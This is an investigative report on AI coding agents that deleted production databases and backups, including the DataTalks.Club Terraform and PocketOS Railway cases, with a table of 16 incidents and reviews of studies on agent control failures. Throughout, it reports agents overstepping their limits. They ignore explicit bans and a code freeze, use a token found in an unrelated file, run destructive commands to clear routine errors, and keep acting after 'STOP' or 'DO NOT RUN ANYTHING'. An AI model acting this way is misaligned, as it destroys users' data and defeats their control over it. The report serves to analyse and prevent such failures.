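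The command removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers. It also removed the development version of the platform, because Grigorev kept development and production in one state file. He noticed when the website stopped loading. One of the deleted tables, which stored students' answers, held 1,943,200 rows.

### Snapshots that AWS deleted with the database

Grigorev was calm at first because AWS took a snapshot every night at 2 AM, but the list of snapshots was empty. The event log showed that AWS had made that morning's snapshot, but clicking the entry did not bring up the snapshot. He had not known that deleting the database would also delete its automated backups.

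Whether the automated backups were deleted with the database depended on a setting. Since 2018, AWS customers have been able to keep these backups when they delete a database, according to *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*. AWS requires whoever deletes a database to choose whether to keep its automated backups and whether to take a final snapshot, and it refuses to delete a database that has deletion protection turned on. Terraform takes these choices from its configuration, so the agent could run `terraform destroy` without being asked about backups. Grigorev had probably never considered those settings.

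Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that promised a one-hour response to production emergencies, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS replied in 40 minutes and confirmed that the database and all its snapshots were gone from his account, but its staff could see a snapshot that he couldn't. An engineer spent most of an hour on a call with him before passing the problem to an internal team, and about a day after the deletion the snapshot reappeared in his account. He rebuilt the database from it and reported that everything was back. He doesn't mention a gap, though a 2 AM snapshot alone would have lacked the next 21 hours of submissions.

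Grigorev is the only source for this account, including the agent's quoted words and AWS's replies. Most of the mistakes he describes are his own, which makes the account more credible than a complaint against a vendor would be. He wrote that he had delegated decisions he should have made himself, relied on backups he had never fully tested, and made the database too easy to delete. He told Rootly that Claude was not to blame. That is arguably too generous. If he did tell the agent to leave production alone, it should have checked what the newly unpacked state file listed before running `destroy`.

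He has since moved the state file online, which would have prevented the duplicates and therefore the cleanup. But Terraform now always tracks the production resources, so a careless `destroy` is more dangerous than it was on the new laptop. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, which addresses that risk directly, though he concedes that someone can switch it off from the command line.

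Grigorev also exports the backups to separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night an automatic job restores the latest backup to a new database, runs a query to check that it works, and keeps the database for a day. This tests the full restore process, which he had not tested before the loss. He still keeps everything in a single AWS account, because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person. An agent with full access to that account could therefore delete the exports too, although old versions of the files remain available after an ordinary deletion.

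In his March post, Grigorev said that agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. He now reads each plan and runs it himself.

### A token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It hosted its database on Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted that database and its backups.

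The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the app for testing changes before release, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. It searched for an API token, a password that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

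In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab printed the same request and confirmed that the request had deleted a production volume. Railway received an ordinary authenticated request, so the claim that an agent sent it without being asked still depends on Crane's account. The agent's written confession adds little evidence, for the same reasons as the Replit agent's.

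The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. According to Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, a volume can have an "instance" in each environment, but the deletion command removes the volume itself. If staging and production used instances of the same volume, a single request could have deleted both. Neither Crane nor Railway says whether this happened.

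Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned him that it could delete data. He wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that Crane's was the broadest type, which covers everything in an account. The limits in Railway's *Public API* show that each of them was partly right:

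| Token | What it can reach | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | Yes, and this was the type the agent found |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace | Yes, in the workspace that held PocketOS |
| Project, for staging | One environment of one project | Probably not, if production had its own volume |
| Project, for production | One environment of one project | Probably |

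Crane was wrong that Railway couldn't limit a token to an environment, but Railway's documentation lists no way to create a token that can only manage domains. If the domains belonged to the live app, even the narrowest suitable token would probably have allowed the agent to delete the live volume. In the forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun had already asked for a read-only token and learned that tokens inherit the access of the user who creates them. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token page made the broadest option the easiest to choose.

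The rule the agent quoted was narrower than Crane suggests when he says it broke explicit safety rules. It bans "destructive/irreversible git commands", and a request to a hosting company isn't a Git command. The agent should still have understood the point of the rule, but this case is weaker evidence of disobedience than the `meteor reset` case, where the ban named the command. PocketOS also had its own project rules, which Crane didn't publish.

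### Why the backups and the delay failed

Railway's volume backups are copy-on-write snapshots. A new snapshot takes up almost no space because it refers to the same stored data as the live volume. When the app later changes a piece of that data, the system keeps the old version for the snapshot. This makes frequent backups cheap, because Railway charges only for data that a snapshot doesn't share with the volume or another snapshot. But the snapshots belong to the volume, and Railway's *Backups* lists the consequence as a caveat: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

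Such copies would have saved the Railway customers who wiped their tables with a Prisma command, because those commands emptied the database but left the volume in place. Crane's claim that the copies protect against none of the failures that matter therefore goes too far. But they are useless when somebody deletes the volume. At least one customer had raised this risk months earlier. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny explained that they often wiped test volumes and feared doing the same to production by accident.

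Railway did have a protection against that accident, but only for people who used its website. A volume deleted in the dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, and Railway emailed the customer a link to restore it. A `volumeDelete` request to the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request, and calls the command a "legacy endpoint". Evidently, only the dashboard's deletion process included the delay. That made some sense when people used the dashboard and tested scripts used the API, but agents improvise as people do and send their commands through the API.

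### What PocketOS finally lost

Many early reports said PocketOS had lost three months of data, which was true when Crane wrote his article. His newest usable backup was three months old, and he had restored it to get customers working again. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

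The three-month gap lasted about two days. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces his post: "They have recovered the data (thank God!)." Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". It is safe to say that PocketOS got its production data back, apparently in full, because both sides agree and Crane had every reason to object to a partial recovery.

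Neither side gives row counts or says how old the recovered copy was. Customers had been using the three-month-old version over the weekend, so somebody presumably had to merge their new bookings with the recovered ones. Crane doesn't describe that work.

It is also unclear which backup Railway used to restore the data. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of everything, whether or not the customer has set up backups. But he also says the deletion made backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests the customer's own snapshots may have survived even though the dashboard did not show them. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, mentioned both kinds in his statement to ABC but did not say which his staff used.

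Cooper and Crane both said that the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when they made contact. But by Crane's earlier account, he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper had replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". So most of the two days was spent finding someone at Railway who could and would restore the data.

### What Railway changed

By 28 April, Railway had made its main fix, which gave `volumeDelete` the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard. It had also begun to delay the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change: "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (`curl` is the program that sent the request). PocketOS noticed its loss immediately and could have undone it under this rule, but a user who loses a rarely used database on a Friday afternoon would have to notice by Sunday afternoon.

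The delay applies to volumes, not to the data stored on them. Railway says an account token can do anything its owner is authorised to do, and Railway's API manages the settings where apps keep their connection strings. An agent with Crane's token could probably have read the database password and dropped the tables. This would have emptied the volume but left its backups in place.

Railway has done less about tokens. Abdelwahab promised to make the choice between them clearer. In November, Railway let workspace administrators see and revoke every workspace token, according to its *Changelog #0315* (2026). Previously, only a token's creator could see it. The change should help teams find forgotten workspace tokens, but it doesn't cover account tokens, the kind the PocketOS agent used.

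Some of the other measures that Railway promoted after the incident have little to do with it. Cooper described a product called Guardrails as "very topical", but its two policies at the time only limited how apps connect to the public internet and would not have stopped a deletion. Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's connection service for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects that the user picks, and claimed that an agent using it can't "go rogue". The service removes the need to leave a token on disk, but an agent that finds an old one there can still use it to send a request outside the service, as the PocketOS agent did.

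Railway now offers point-in-time recovery that reaches back about four weeks, but its *Back Up and Restore Postgres* guide warns that only off-site dumps survive the deletion of a project or volume. The guide recommends a nightly job that uploads a dump to separate storage, but its instructions create that storage inside the same project. A customer who follows them may end up with another backup that the same token can delete. The guide mentions storage outside Railway as an alternative, which is clearly the better choice after the PocketOS deletion.

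An August 2026 copy of Railway's volume instructions still said that the API deletes a volume permanently, with no mention of the 48 hours. This outdated warning is fairly harmless, since it makes people more careful.

### Two recoveries that depended on the provider

Grigorev and Crane both got their data back from copies that they couldn't see, through staff they had trouble reaching.

| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
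|---|---|---|
| What the agent deleted | Everything in a Terraform state file | One storage volume |
| Newest backup the customer could use | None | Three months old |
| Copy that saved the data | A snapshot hidden from the customer | Unclear: either the customer's own snapshots or Railway's disaster backups |
| How the customer got help | A more expensive support plan | A public complaint, then the chief executive |
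| Time until the data returned | About a day | About two days |

Grigorev's recovery route is open to anyone who pays for it. In its manual, AWS advises customers who delete a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days".

Railway employees had told customers the opposite. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) deleting the wrong volume, which held production data, through the same `volumeDelete` request. antjanlaban asked whether Railway had any copy, even a raw one, and an employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. About a month earlier, in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), another employee said that apart from the 48-hour window, "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes".

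Those answers seem to conflict with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone. The support staff may not have known about the backups, or Railway may have reserved them for failures of its own equipment and made an exception for Crane. Crane's article had more than 6.8 million views by the time ABC reported on it. There is no proof that the attention influenced Railway, and the two volumes may have differed in some relevant way. But if Abdelwahab's description is accurate, Railway probably also had a copy of antjanlaban's data when its employee said there was nothing to restore.

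## What the reports share in tools, permissions and backups

The DataTalks.Club and PocketOS losses began outside the database, but they have much in common with the rest in credentials, instructions and backups. The table compares 16 reports in rough date order. In 15 of them, an agent reportedly emptied or deleted a database. In the other, the Antigravity loss of 800,000 records, the agent caused a problem, and the tables disappeared after something the user did.

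| Case | Task | Command | How the agent got access | Approval setting | Instruction | Backup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm *db` (Cursor) | Unknown | `rm *db` | Files on the user's machine | Auto-run, apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SaaStr (Replit) | Build an app; last request unknown | Schema push, by the agent's account | Development and the live app shared a database | Unknown | Freeze, ignored | Replit's database history | Restored |
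| Per_Swede (Cursor) | Fix a 409 error | A reset; wording unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Standing ban, ignored | Unknown | Unknown |
| kutu95 (Cursor) | Unknown | `supabase db reset` | The user connected it | Ran without asking | Repeated bans, ignored | Unknown | Unknown |
| `meteor reset` (Cursor) | Read-only check | `meteor reset` | Local database | Unknown | Ban naming the command, ignored | A few weeks old | Old copy recoverable |
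| BrightMind2024 (Cursor) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Restored |
| DataTalks.Club (Claude Code) | Delete duplicate resources | `terraform destroy` | The user's AWS account | Prompts off | Told to leave production alone | Deleted too; AWS had a hidden copy | Restored |
| 800,000 records (Antigravity) | Unknown | Schema push, then the user's repair | The project's settings, probably | Unknown | Unknown | Same-day copy; restore failed | Unknown |
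| guitarfire (Antigravity) | Fix admin access | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None, apparently | Rebuilding by hand |
| PocketOS (Cursor) | Routine task in staging | `volumeDelete` | Token in an unrelated file | Unknown | Ban on destructive Git commands | Deleted too; older copy from three months before | Restored |
| Winifred (program unknown) | Unknown | `docker compose down -v` | Unknown | Planning mode | Ban on any changes, ignored | Off-site | Partly recovered |
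| 87 tables (Claude Code) | Add one field | Unknown | `.env` file with the live address | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wisp (Claude Code) | Request unknown | `prisma migrate diff` | Leftover `.env` file | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Supabase site (Claude Code) | Fix schema and content | `prisma migrate diff` | The user connected it | Autonomous run | Unknown | Partial | Most or all recovered |
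| Paying customer (Replit, undated) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Told never to repeat it, ignored | Unknown | Unknown |
| Emptied tables (Replit, undated) | Unknown | A migration, by the agent's account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Copies elsewhere | User still had copies |

The most common entry is "unknown". Eleven reports don't include the approval setting, and six don't make clear how the agent reached the data. People usually write these posts to get help or complain and leave out settings that later turn out to matter, so the counts that follow are minimums.

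The Supabase site fared better than first reported. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, published in August 2026 by a company that sells security software for agents, tracks five edits to the developer's original post. In the last edit, the developer reported restoring everything within hours. Google's Gemini had recovered 96 pages, and the rest came from backups and rebuilding. The developer also said that Claude Opus 5 had written the prompt that started the run, and that the site was a low-stakes test project.

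### Small requests and obstacles

In six of the seven cases where the request is reasonably clear, the user asked the agent for something small: to fix an error, restore admin access, add a field, run a check, delete duplicates, or do a routine task in staging. In the seventh, the Supabase site, the developer let the agent find and fix problems on its own. Most requests to coding agents are probably small, so these cases are poor evidence that small requests are riskier than large ones.

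A more useful pattern is what came between the request and the loss. In seven cases the agent had met an obstacle that a deletion might have cleared:

- a script that no longer matched the database (`rm *db`)
- a 409 error (Per_Swede)
- a database that probably wasn't responding (`meteor reset`)
- duplicates that wouldn't delete cleanly (DataTalks.Club)
- a failed connection (guitarfire)
- a credential mismatch (PocketOS)
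- a schema warning (the 87 tables)

Some of these obstacles are known from the agents' own explanations, which are weak evidence of motive. But the obstacles are ordinary, and deletion does remove many of them. If the shop's `customers` table doesn't match its code, dropping and rebuilding the table fixes the mismatch. If the table holds only test data, almost nothing is lost.

The Wisp and Supabase site cases are exceptions. Neither account mentions an obstacle just before the loss, and both agents ran a command that normally prints a comparison, so teaching agents to stop at errors wouldn't have helped.

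### Live data and available credentials

At least nine of the databases held live data. In five of those cases (SaaStr, the 87 tables, Wisp, the Supabase site and the 800,000 records), the agent ran, or very probably ran, a command intended for development against the live database. The DataTalks.Club and PocketOS agents deleted infrastructure, and the commands in the other two cases are unknown. The `rm *db` and `meteor reset` losses happened on the users' own machines. Development commands run against production databases therefore form the largest group among the serious losses, but they account for less than a third of the cases in the table.

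In all ten cases where the access is reasonably clear, the agent used a connection or credential that already existed, but some users hadn't meant to make it available. kutu95, Grigorev and the Supabase developer had all knowingly connected their agents or let them use their accounts. Crane's token and Wisp's leftover password were there by oversight, and Lemkin didn't know that his development sessions could reach live records. Advice to think carefully before granting access would have done little for these three, who didn't know they had granted it. PocketOS is the only case in which the agent reportedly searched for a credential outside the files for its task.

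An agent that uses a person's account can also bypass checks that would otherwise apply to it. According to Adversa AI, which draws on the *Financial Times*, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated a production environment in December 2025, which took down a cost-reporting service in one region for about 13 hours. Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but it had inherited an engineer's unusually broad permissions. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said any developer tool could have caused the outage. Both accounts could be right, since the role was a human mistake but the agent's decision to delete the environment turned that mistake into an outage.

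### How much a written rule was worth

Eight of the 16 users, or their software, had given the agent an instruction relevant to the loss. In six of those cases, the agent did something the instruction clearly prohibited. The other two are less clear because PocketOS's published rule covered Git commands, and Grigorev's agent deleted production with a command it had proposed for removing duplicates.

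It is harder to show that the rule was the only barrier. SaaStr said Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and Grigorev had turned off Claude Code's approval prompts and had no deletion protection. The approval setting is unknown for most of the others. Nobody in the table describes an agent getting past a read-only account or another enforced block.

These cases can't show how often written rules fail, because when a rule works there is no loss to report. Users occasionally report near misses. In *Cursor Agent Knowingly Ignored Global Rules*, the user blooming reported that an agent ran `npx supabase db push` against production despite a rule to work only on the local copy. The user wrote that this "could have been catastrophic" but described no loss.

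### Yan's study of 30 control failures

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examines similar failures more systematically, using public GitHub issues about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI opened between January 2025 and 8 September 2026. None of its cases is a database reset.

A first search found 137 issues. Yan chose 16 that looked informative and read them in full, but didn't record the reasons for choosing them. A broader search found 1,161 issues. A script ranked these by signs that the agent had done something consequential, that the user had expected some control over it, and that someone had tried to intervene or recover. Yan then read digests of the 90 highest-ranked issues that the first search hadn't covered. To qualify, an issue had to show the user's goal, the control they expected, and an action or change with real consequences. It also had to show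 that the agent crossed the expected boundary or that a feature for stopping or recovering failed. Twenty-eight issues supplied 30 episodes: 14 from Claude Code, 12 from Codex and four from Gemini CLI.

For each episode, Yan compared the boundary the user had relied on with what the software enforced, and recorded where the two came apart.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An enforced control failed | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 rules as active, but its agent deleted a Git branch that they protected |
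| The control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Claude Code loaded a folder's safety rules only when the agent opened files with one particular tool, so edits through the terminal skipped them |
| The user treated a written instruction as enforced | 5 | After a move command failed, the agent ran `rm -rf` on the original folders and deleted five projects |
| The user didn't know about a capability | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten commits |

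Cursor's protections fit Yan's largest category. IAmX's list of approved commands covered only the terminal, and Cursor's file-deletion protection covered only built-in tools. Both controls worked within those limits, but their names didn't indicate what they left unprotected. Crane had a similar problem with Railway's token.

In 16 of the 30 episodes, the user noticed only after damage had occurred. Nine users noticed during the action, and five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects. Nobody noticed before the action began, but Yan's selection almost guaranteed that result, because a user who spots and refuses a dangerous command has no consequential action to report. Stepping in fully contained the problem in only six episodes and partly contained it in eight. When one Gemini CLI user typed "STOP", the agent stopped editing but then ran a destructive Git command to undo its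 changes, without checking for unsaved work.

The sample can't be used to estimate rates, because Yan deliberately chose well-documented cases and left unread 510 of the issues that the script had rated promising. New kinds of technical failure were still turning up in the last batch. One person did all the coding, and a planned consistency check never took place. Yan therefore cautions that the 17 episodes don't show that 57% of control failures are of this kind, and that the 14 episodes from Claude Code don't show that it is less safe than Gemini CLI. The study is better evidence that these failures exist and of how they happen, especially in the episodes where someone reproduced the fault or traced it in the code.

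### Which copies survived

In eight of the 16 cases, the user recovered some data or still had a usable copy. Where the location of that copy is known, the agent's command either couldn't reach it or didn't. SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recovered their databases from copies the host held. Winifred had off-site backups, and the Supabase developer and one of the Replit users had copies elsewhere. This pattern is partly true by definition, since a copy the command had deleted couldn't have helped.

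The agent hadn't touched the Antigravity user's backup from that morning, but restoring it failed with an error. Atlas (2026), a guide from a company that makes database tools, describes a similar and well-known human accident, GitLab's 2017 outage. Somebody ran a command on the main database instead of the secondary one, and GitLab then discovered that none of its five backup methods had worked. Without a test restore like the one Grigorev runs every night, nobody can be sure that a backup will work.

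Whether a host can recover data depends on how it was lost. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after a command run inside the database deleted a business's bookings, customers and financial records. The post doesn't mention an agent. Docrocket-mad cited Railway's statement that it keeps disaster backups whether or not the customer has set up any. The reply that became the thread's official solution called PocketOS's case and this one "two very different scenarios". According to the reply, PocketOS had lost a volume, while docrocket-mad's volume was intact and the database had executed a valid command.

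That explanation is incomplete, because an off-site copy of the disk from before the command would still contain the tables. Railway may replace those copies too quickly, or it may reserve them for lost volumes. Either way, an agent that deletes a Railway volume may now do less lasting harm than one that drops the tables inside it. Docrocket-mad said the blog post about PocketOS had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does", and started trying to recover the records from the database's change log.

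### The same mistakes without an agent

Of the losses caused by a person rather than an agent, Bila's in June 2025 most resembles the agents' resets. Bila accepted a reset that Prisma suggested, although the prompt warned that all data would be lost. The database, hosted on Prisma's free plan, held six months of research, including more than 180 protocols. The thread ends with a reply from Prisma's staff that an automatic backup might exist, but that restoring it would require a paid plan.

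Laravel developers have wiped databases by running tests. Laravel's tests can begin by dropping every table and rebuilding the schema, normally in a temporary database. In *How I destroyed the staging database*, Deleu (2017) had cached the app's settings, which stores them in one file so that the app starts faster. That file contained the address of a staging database that all the developers shared, so the tests ran there instead of in a temporary database. Deleu restored a snapshot in about 20 minutes and recommended giving each project a database account that can't drop tables, which is still good advice for anyone running an agent.

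RealWorldDev described a similar accident in *Upgrading Laravel 9 to 10 deleted database data*. Every local table except the migration record was empty, and RealWorldDev at first blamed the upgrade. Another user suggested that tests had run with an outdated cache, and RealWorldDev remembered running some just beforehand. If an agent had been doing the upgrade, it would have been an obvious suspect. Some reports in the table may also name the wrong cause, particularly those that don't include the command that was run.

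| Mistake | With an agent | No agent mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a live database after a warning | The 87 tables, possibly | Bila |
| Giving the live address as the shadow database | Wisp and the Supabase site | Four Railway users |
| Deleting a production volume through Railway's API | PocketOS | antjanlaban |
| Running tests against a database someone needed | None of the 16 | Deleu and RealWorldDev |

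People also delete things to get past an error. Antjanlaban's database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place, and Antjanlaban deleted the wrong one while trying to resolve the conflict. These comparisons show that the mistakes don't require an agent, but not whether agents make them more often than people do. The people involved might also have followed a chatbot's advice without mentioning it.

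### What an agent adds

Adversa AI argues that competent engineers routinely make all these errors, but that agents make them more dangerous because they work faster. A person types one command and watches the result, so they see the effect of a mistake about a second later. An agent can run dozens of commands a minute without checking.

This argument works better for files than for databases. Seeing the result a second after a committed `DROP` doesn't bring the table back, and Bila's reset was as final as an agent's. Closer watching would have helped most at DataTalks.Club, where the cleanup ran for some time before the command that caused the data loss.

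The number of commands probably matters more than the speed of any one. If, for illustration, one command in 10,000 were a disastrous mistake no matter who ran it, someone who ran 5,000 commands in a year would have about a 39% chance of making at least one. An agent that ran 100,000 would almost certainly make one. The real error rates are unknown and could well differ between people and agents.

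Agents may also be more persistent after an error. Railway's Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Oleg's *The Day AI Went Rogue* gives a second-hand account of a GitHub Copilot user who asked for a local fix in May 2026. The agent reportedly pushed changes to the production branch, then erased 57 unpublished commits during an attempted recovery. But people can also make things worse, as the Antigravity user did while trying to undo the agent's push, and the agent working on the Supabase site stopped and reported the damage without being asked. Agents kept going at the seven obstacles listed earlier, but those cases don't establish that people would have stopped.

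Agents also let people run commands they would not have found or understood alone. Lemkin, who was vibe coding, is the clearest example. But inexperience explains only some of the incidents in the table. Grigorev includes Terraform in the courses he teaches, according to Rootly. The Antigravity user knew enough to refuse a reset and try baselining, and Wisp is a software company. An experienced developer can still be unfamiliar with a particular dangerous option, such as the shadow database setting, and an agent may use it before the developer has a reason to read the manual.

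### Who could have prevented the losses

The case for blaming the user is that only the user knew which data mattered. The user also chose the agent's access and, on most services, decided whether to keep a separate backup. Many of Grigorev's public critics took this view. In the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), the commenter grizmaldi pointed out that Terraform separates planning from applying so that somebody can check the plan first, and wrote that it made no difference whether a person or a bot ran the commands. Readers of Tom's Hardware said much the same about backups.

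The users in the DataTalks.Club and Supabase site cases could have withheld the agent's access or required their approval for each command. Lemkin had less control in the SaaStr case, because Replit gave him no easy way to keep development away from live data. Crane's case falls in between, because he left a powerful token in a file, but Railway's token page made it hard to see what the token could do.

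The `meteor reset` case is the best example for those who blame the companies behind the models and agents, because the agent ran a command that a written rule banned by name. A contractor who did that would be at fault even if the client had poor backups. Sometimes the product also fails to enforce its own restrictions. Adversa AI describes a Cursor user who wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" while using Plan Mode in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then deleted about 70 files and stopped tests on two other machines. A Cursor employee confirmed a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits.

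The agents in the table used Anthropic and Google models, ranging from Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, so better models haven't ended these losses. They may have made them rarer, but nobody can tell without knowing how many sessions went well. In half the cases, there is no known instruction that the agent could have disobeyed. Agent makers can still do a lot to prevent losses through default settings. After an Antigravity agent erased a user's D: drive in late 2025, Google released Secure Mode, which requires approval for terminal commands and confines the agent to its project folder. The folder limit wouldn't protect a remote database, though the approval step might.

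Database toolmakers could have prevented a larger share of these losses. In eight cases the command was, or very probably was, a reset, a push or a comparison from a development tool. Prisma's Madden calls such losses "tool failures", and Bila's reset fits that description. When Prisma added its check for agents in August 2025, it said the tool could recognise Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit. Claude Code ran the `migrate diff` commands that wiped data at Wisp and the Supabase site, so a check that recognises the agent still fails if it doesn't cover the command. Changes to a database toolkit would not have stopped `rm *db`, `docker compose down -v`, `terraform destroy` or `volumeDelete`.

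Hosts are better placed than anyone else to separate development from production by default and to keep copies that the customer's credentials don't reach. Replit and Railway both changed their products after a loss, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's blog post as admitting some culpability. A host can't tell from an authenticated request whether a person or an agent sent it, or whether the customer will regret it. A delay before deletion works without that information, so it is hard to excuse Railway for offering one on its website but not in its API. Hosts have no control over a database on the user's own laptop, though, and Railway still leaves customers to arrange their own protection against a `DROP`.

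A host's defence is weaker when the agent is its own. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, an undated post by johanstivenrengifo, describes asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent allegedly deleted the PostgreSQL service and its disk, then set up an empty replacement. The claim rests on the user's word, and the deletion might not have taken effect. When another Railway customer reported a similar loss in May 2026, Railway's support bot replied that the changes had been discarded and the data should still be there. If johanstivenrengifo's disk was deleted, the agent, the command and the storage involved were all Railway's.

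## What the public record counts and what it misses

The 16 cases compared above include only incidents that somebody posted and a search could find. They show how agents come to wipe databases, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Two pairs of researchers have counted agent failures on a larger scale, also from public reports, but neither gives a separate figure for databases.

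### 547 failures on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub trackers of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Most of these issues have nothing to do with safety, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First, three language models classified each issue, and a majority vote left 789. Al Hasan and two annotators then read those and kept 547, removing setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, bugs with no practical effect, and duplicate reports of the same incident.

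The annotators sorted the 547 failures into categories, and an issue could belong to several. The two annotators first coded 100 issues together as training, then coded samples of 30 and 39 on their own to check agreement. Their agreement with Al Hasan's coding was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. This is good evidence that trained readers apply the categories consistently.

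Al Hasan and Biswas report no check of the 15,797 issues that the models rejected, so their paper does not show how many relevant cases the filter missed. They acknowledge that the filter favours precision over completeness, so weakly documented cases may be missing. The filter could easily have excluded a two-line complaint about an emptied table.

The annotators coded 134 of the 547 issues as destructive operations and recorded data loss as a consequence in 170. Both categories cover much more than databases. A destructive operation is an irreversible command that deletes data, code or system files without authorisation, and the paper's main example is an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code. Data loss also includes corrupted files and damaged repositories. If the coding is right, the sample contains at most 170 database losses, and the true number is probably far lower because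 coding agents work mostly on files. The annotated dataset is public, so anyone could count the database losses by rereading those issues.

The count ends around January 2026, before the losses at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and the Supabase site. It also misses reports that exist only on the forums run by Cursor, Replit and Google, because it uses GitHub. Those forums supplied about half of the 16 cases.

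In the study, 77 of the destructive operations happened while an agent was fixing a bug and 65 during setup or configuration (some issues involved both). That fits the cases in which an agent met an error and deleted something to clear it. But Al Hasan and Biswas warn that these figures show where reported failures cluster and can't be used to estimate how likely each kind of task is to fail. Bug fixing may lead the list partly because people ask for it so often.

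### Cyera's 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the security company Cyera on 28 May 2026, started with 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from incident catalogues, the security press, research and online discussions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped them, then people reviewed the results and verified 344 cases as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, according to Cyera, an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

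Halamish and Tokarev's totals don't add up. They count 59 incidents under poor access control, 22 under exposed data and 137 under real-world damage, which makes 218, 30 more than their overall total. Some incidents may belong to two categories, which would explain the difference, but their post doesn't mention any overlap. It also gives 65 deletions in the text and 69 in a chart, and the chart's four figures add up to 138, although its title gives 137. These differences aren't large, but they suggest that the numbers are approximate.

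"Deletion" is again a broad term, covering dropped databases, erased files, destroyed Git histories and dismantled cloud resources. Halamish and Tokarev write that in almost all of these cases a coding agent had access to a shell or repository and ran without a confirmation step. It is hard to see how they established this, since most of the 16 reports compared earlier don't include the approval setting and Cyera was using public accounts of the same kind. Cyera also sells data-security products, so it benefits from a finding that simple controls would prevent most of the damage.

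Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and then a jump starting in December, which it attributes to the arrival of autonomous coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor's agent. That explanation doesn't fit the dates very well, since both tools could already run commands by February 2025.

The GitHub study shows a different pattern. Al Hasan and Biswas counted category labels by month, and some issues carried more than one label. The total rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and 182 in August, fell to 99 in October, and had risen to 179 by December. If agents had suddenly become much more destructive in December, GitHub users would probably have reported more failures than in August. The two counts used different criteria, so both could be accurate. But Cyera's jump may reflect when journalists and researchers started writing about these failures more than when the failures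 began.

### How a loss drops out of the count

For a loss to appear in a catalogue, somebody has to notice it, trace it to an agent and post about it. Somebody else then has to find the post and add it. Even if most losses pass most of these steps, few may reach the end. The percentages here are invented, except that the last one matches a small check described below:

| Step | Share that passes | Losses left |
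|---|---|---|
| An agent empties a database | | 1,000 |
| Somebody notices | 80% | 800 |
| They trace it to the agent | 80% | 640 |
| They post about it | 10% | 64 |
| A researcher or editor finds the post | 50% | 32 |
| A catalogue includes it | 25% | 8 |

If users posted about 40% of the losses they traced instead of 10%, the catalogue would contain 32 cases, from the same 1,000 losses.

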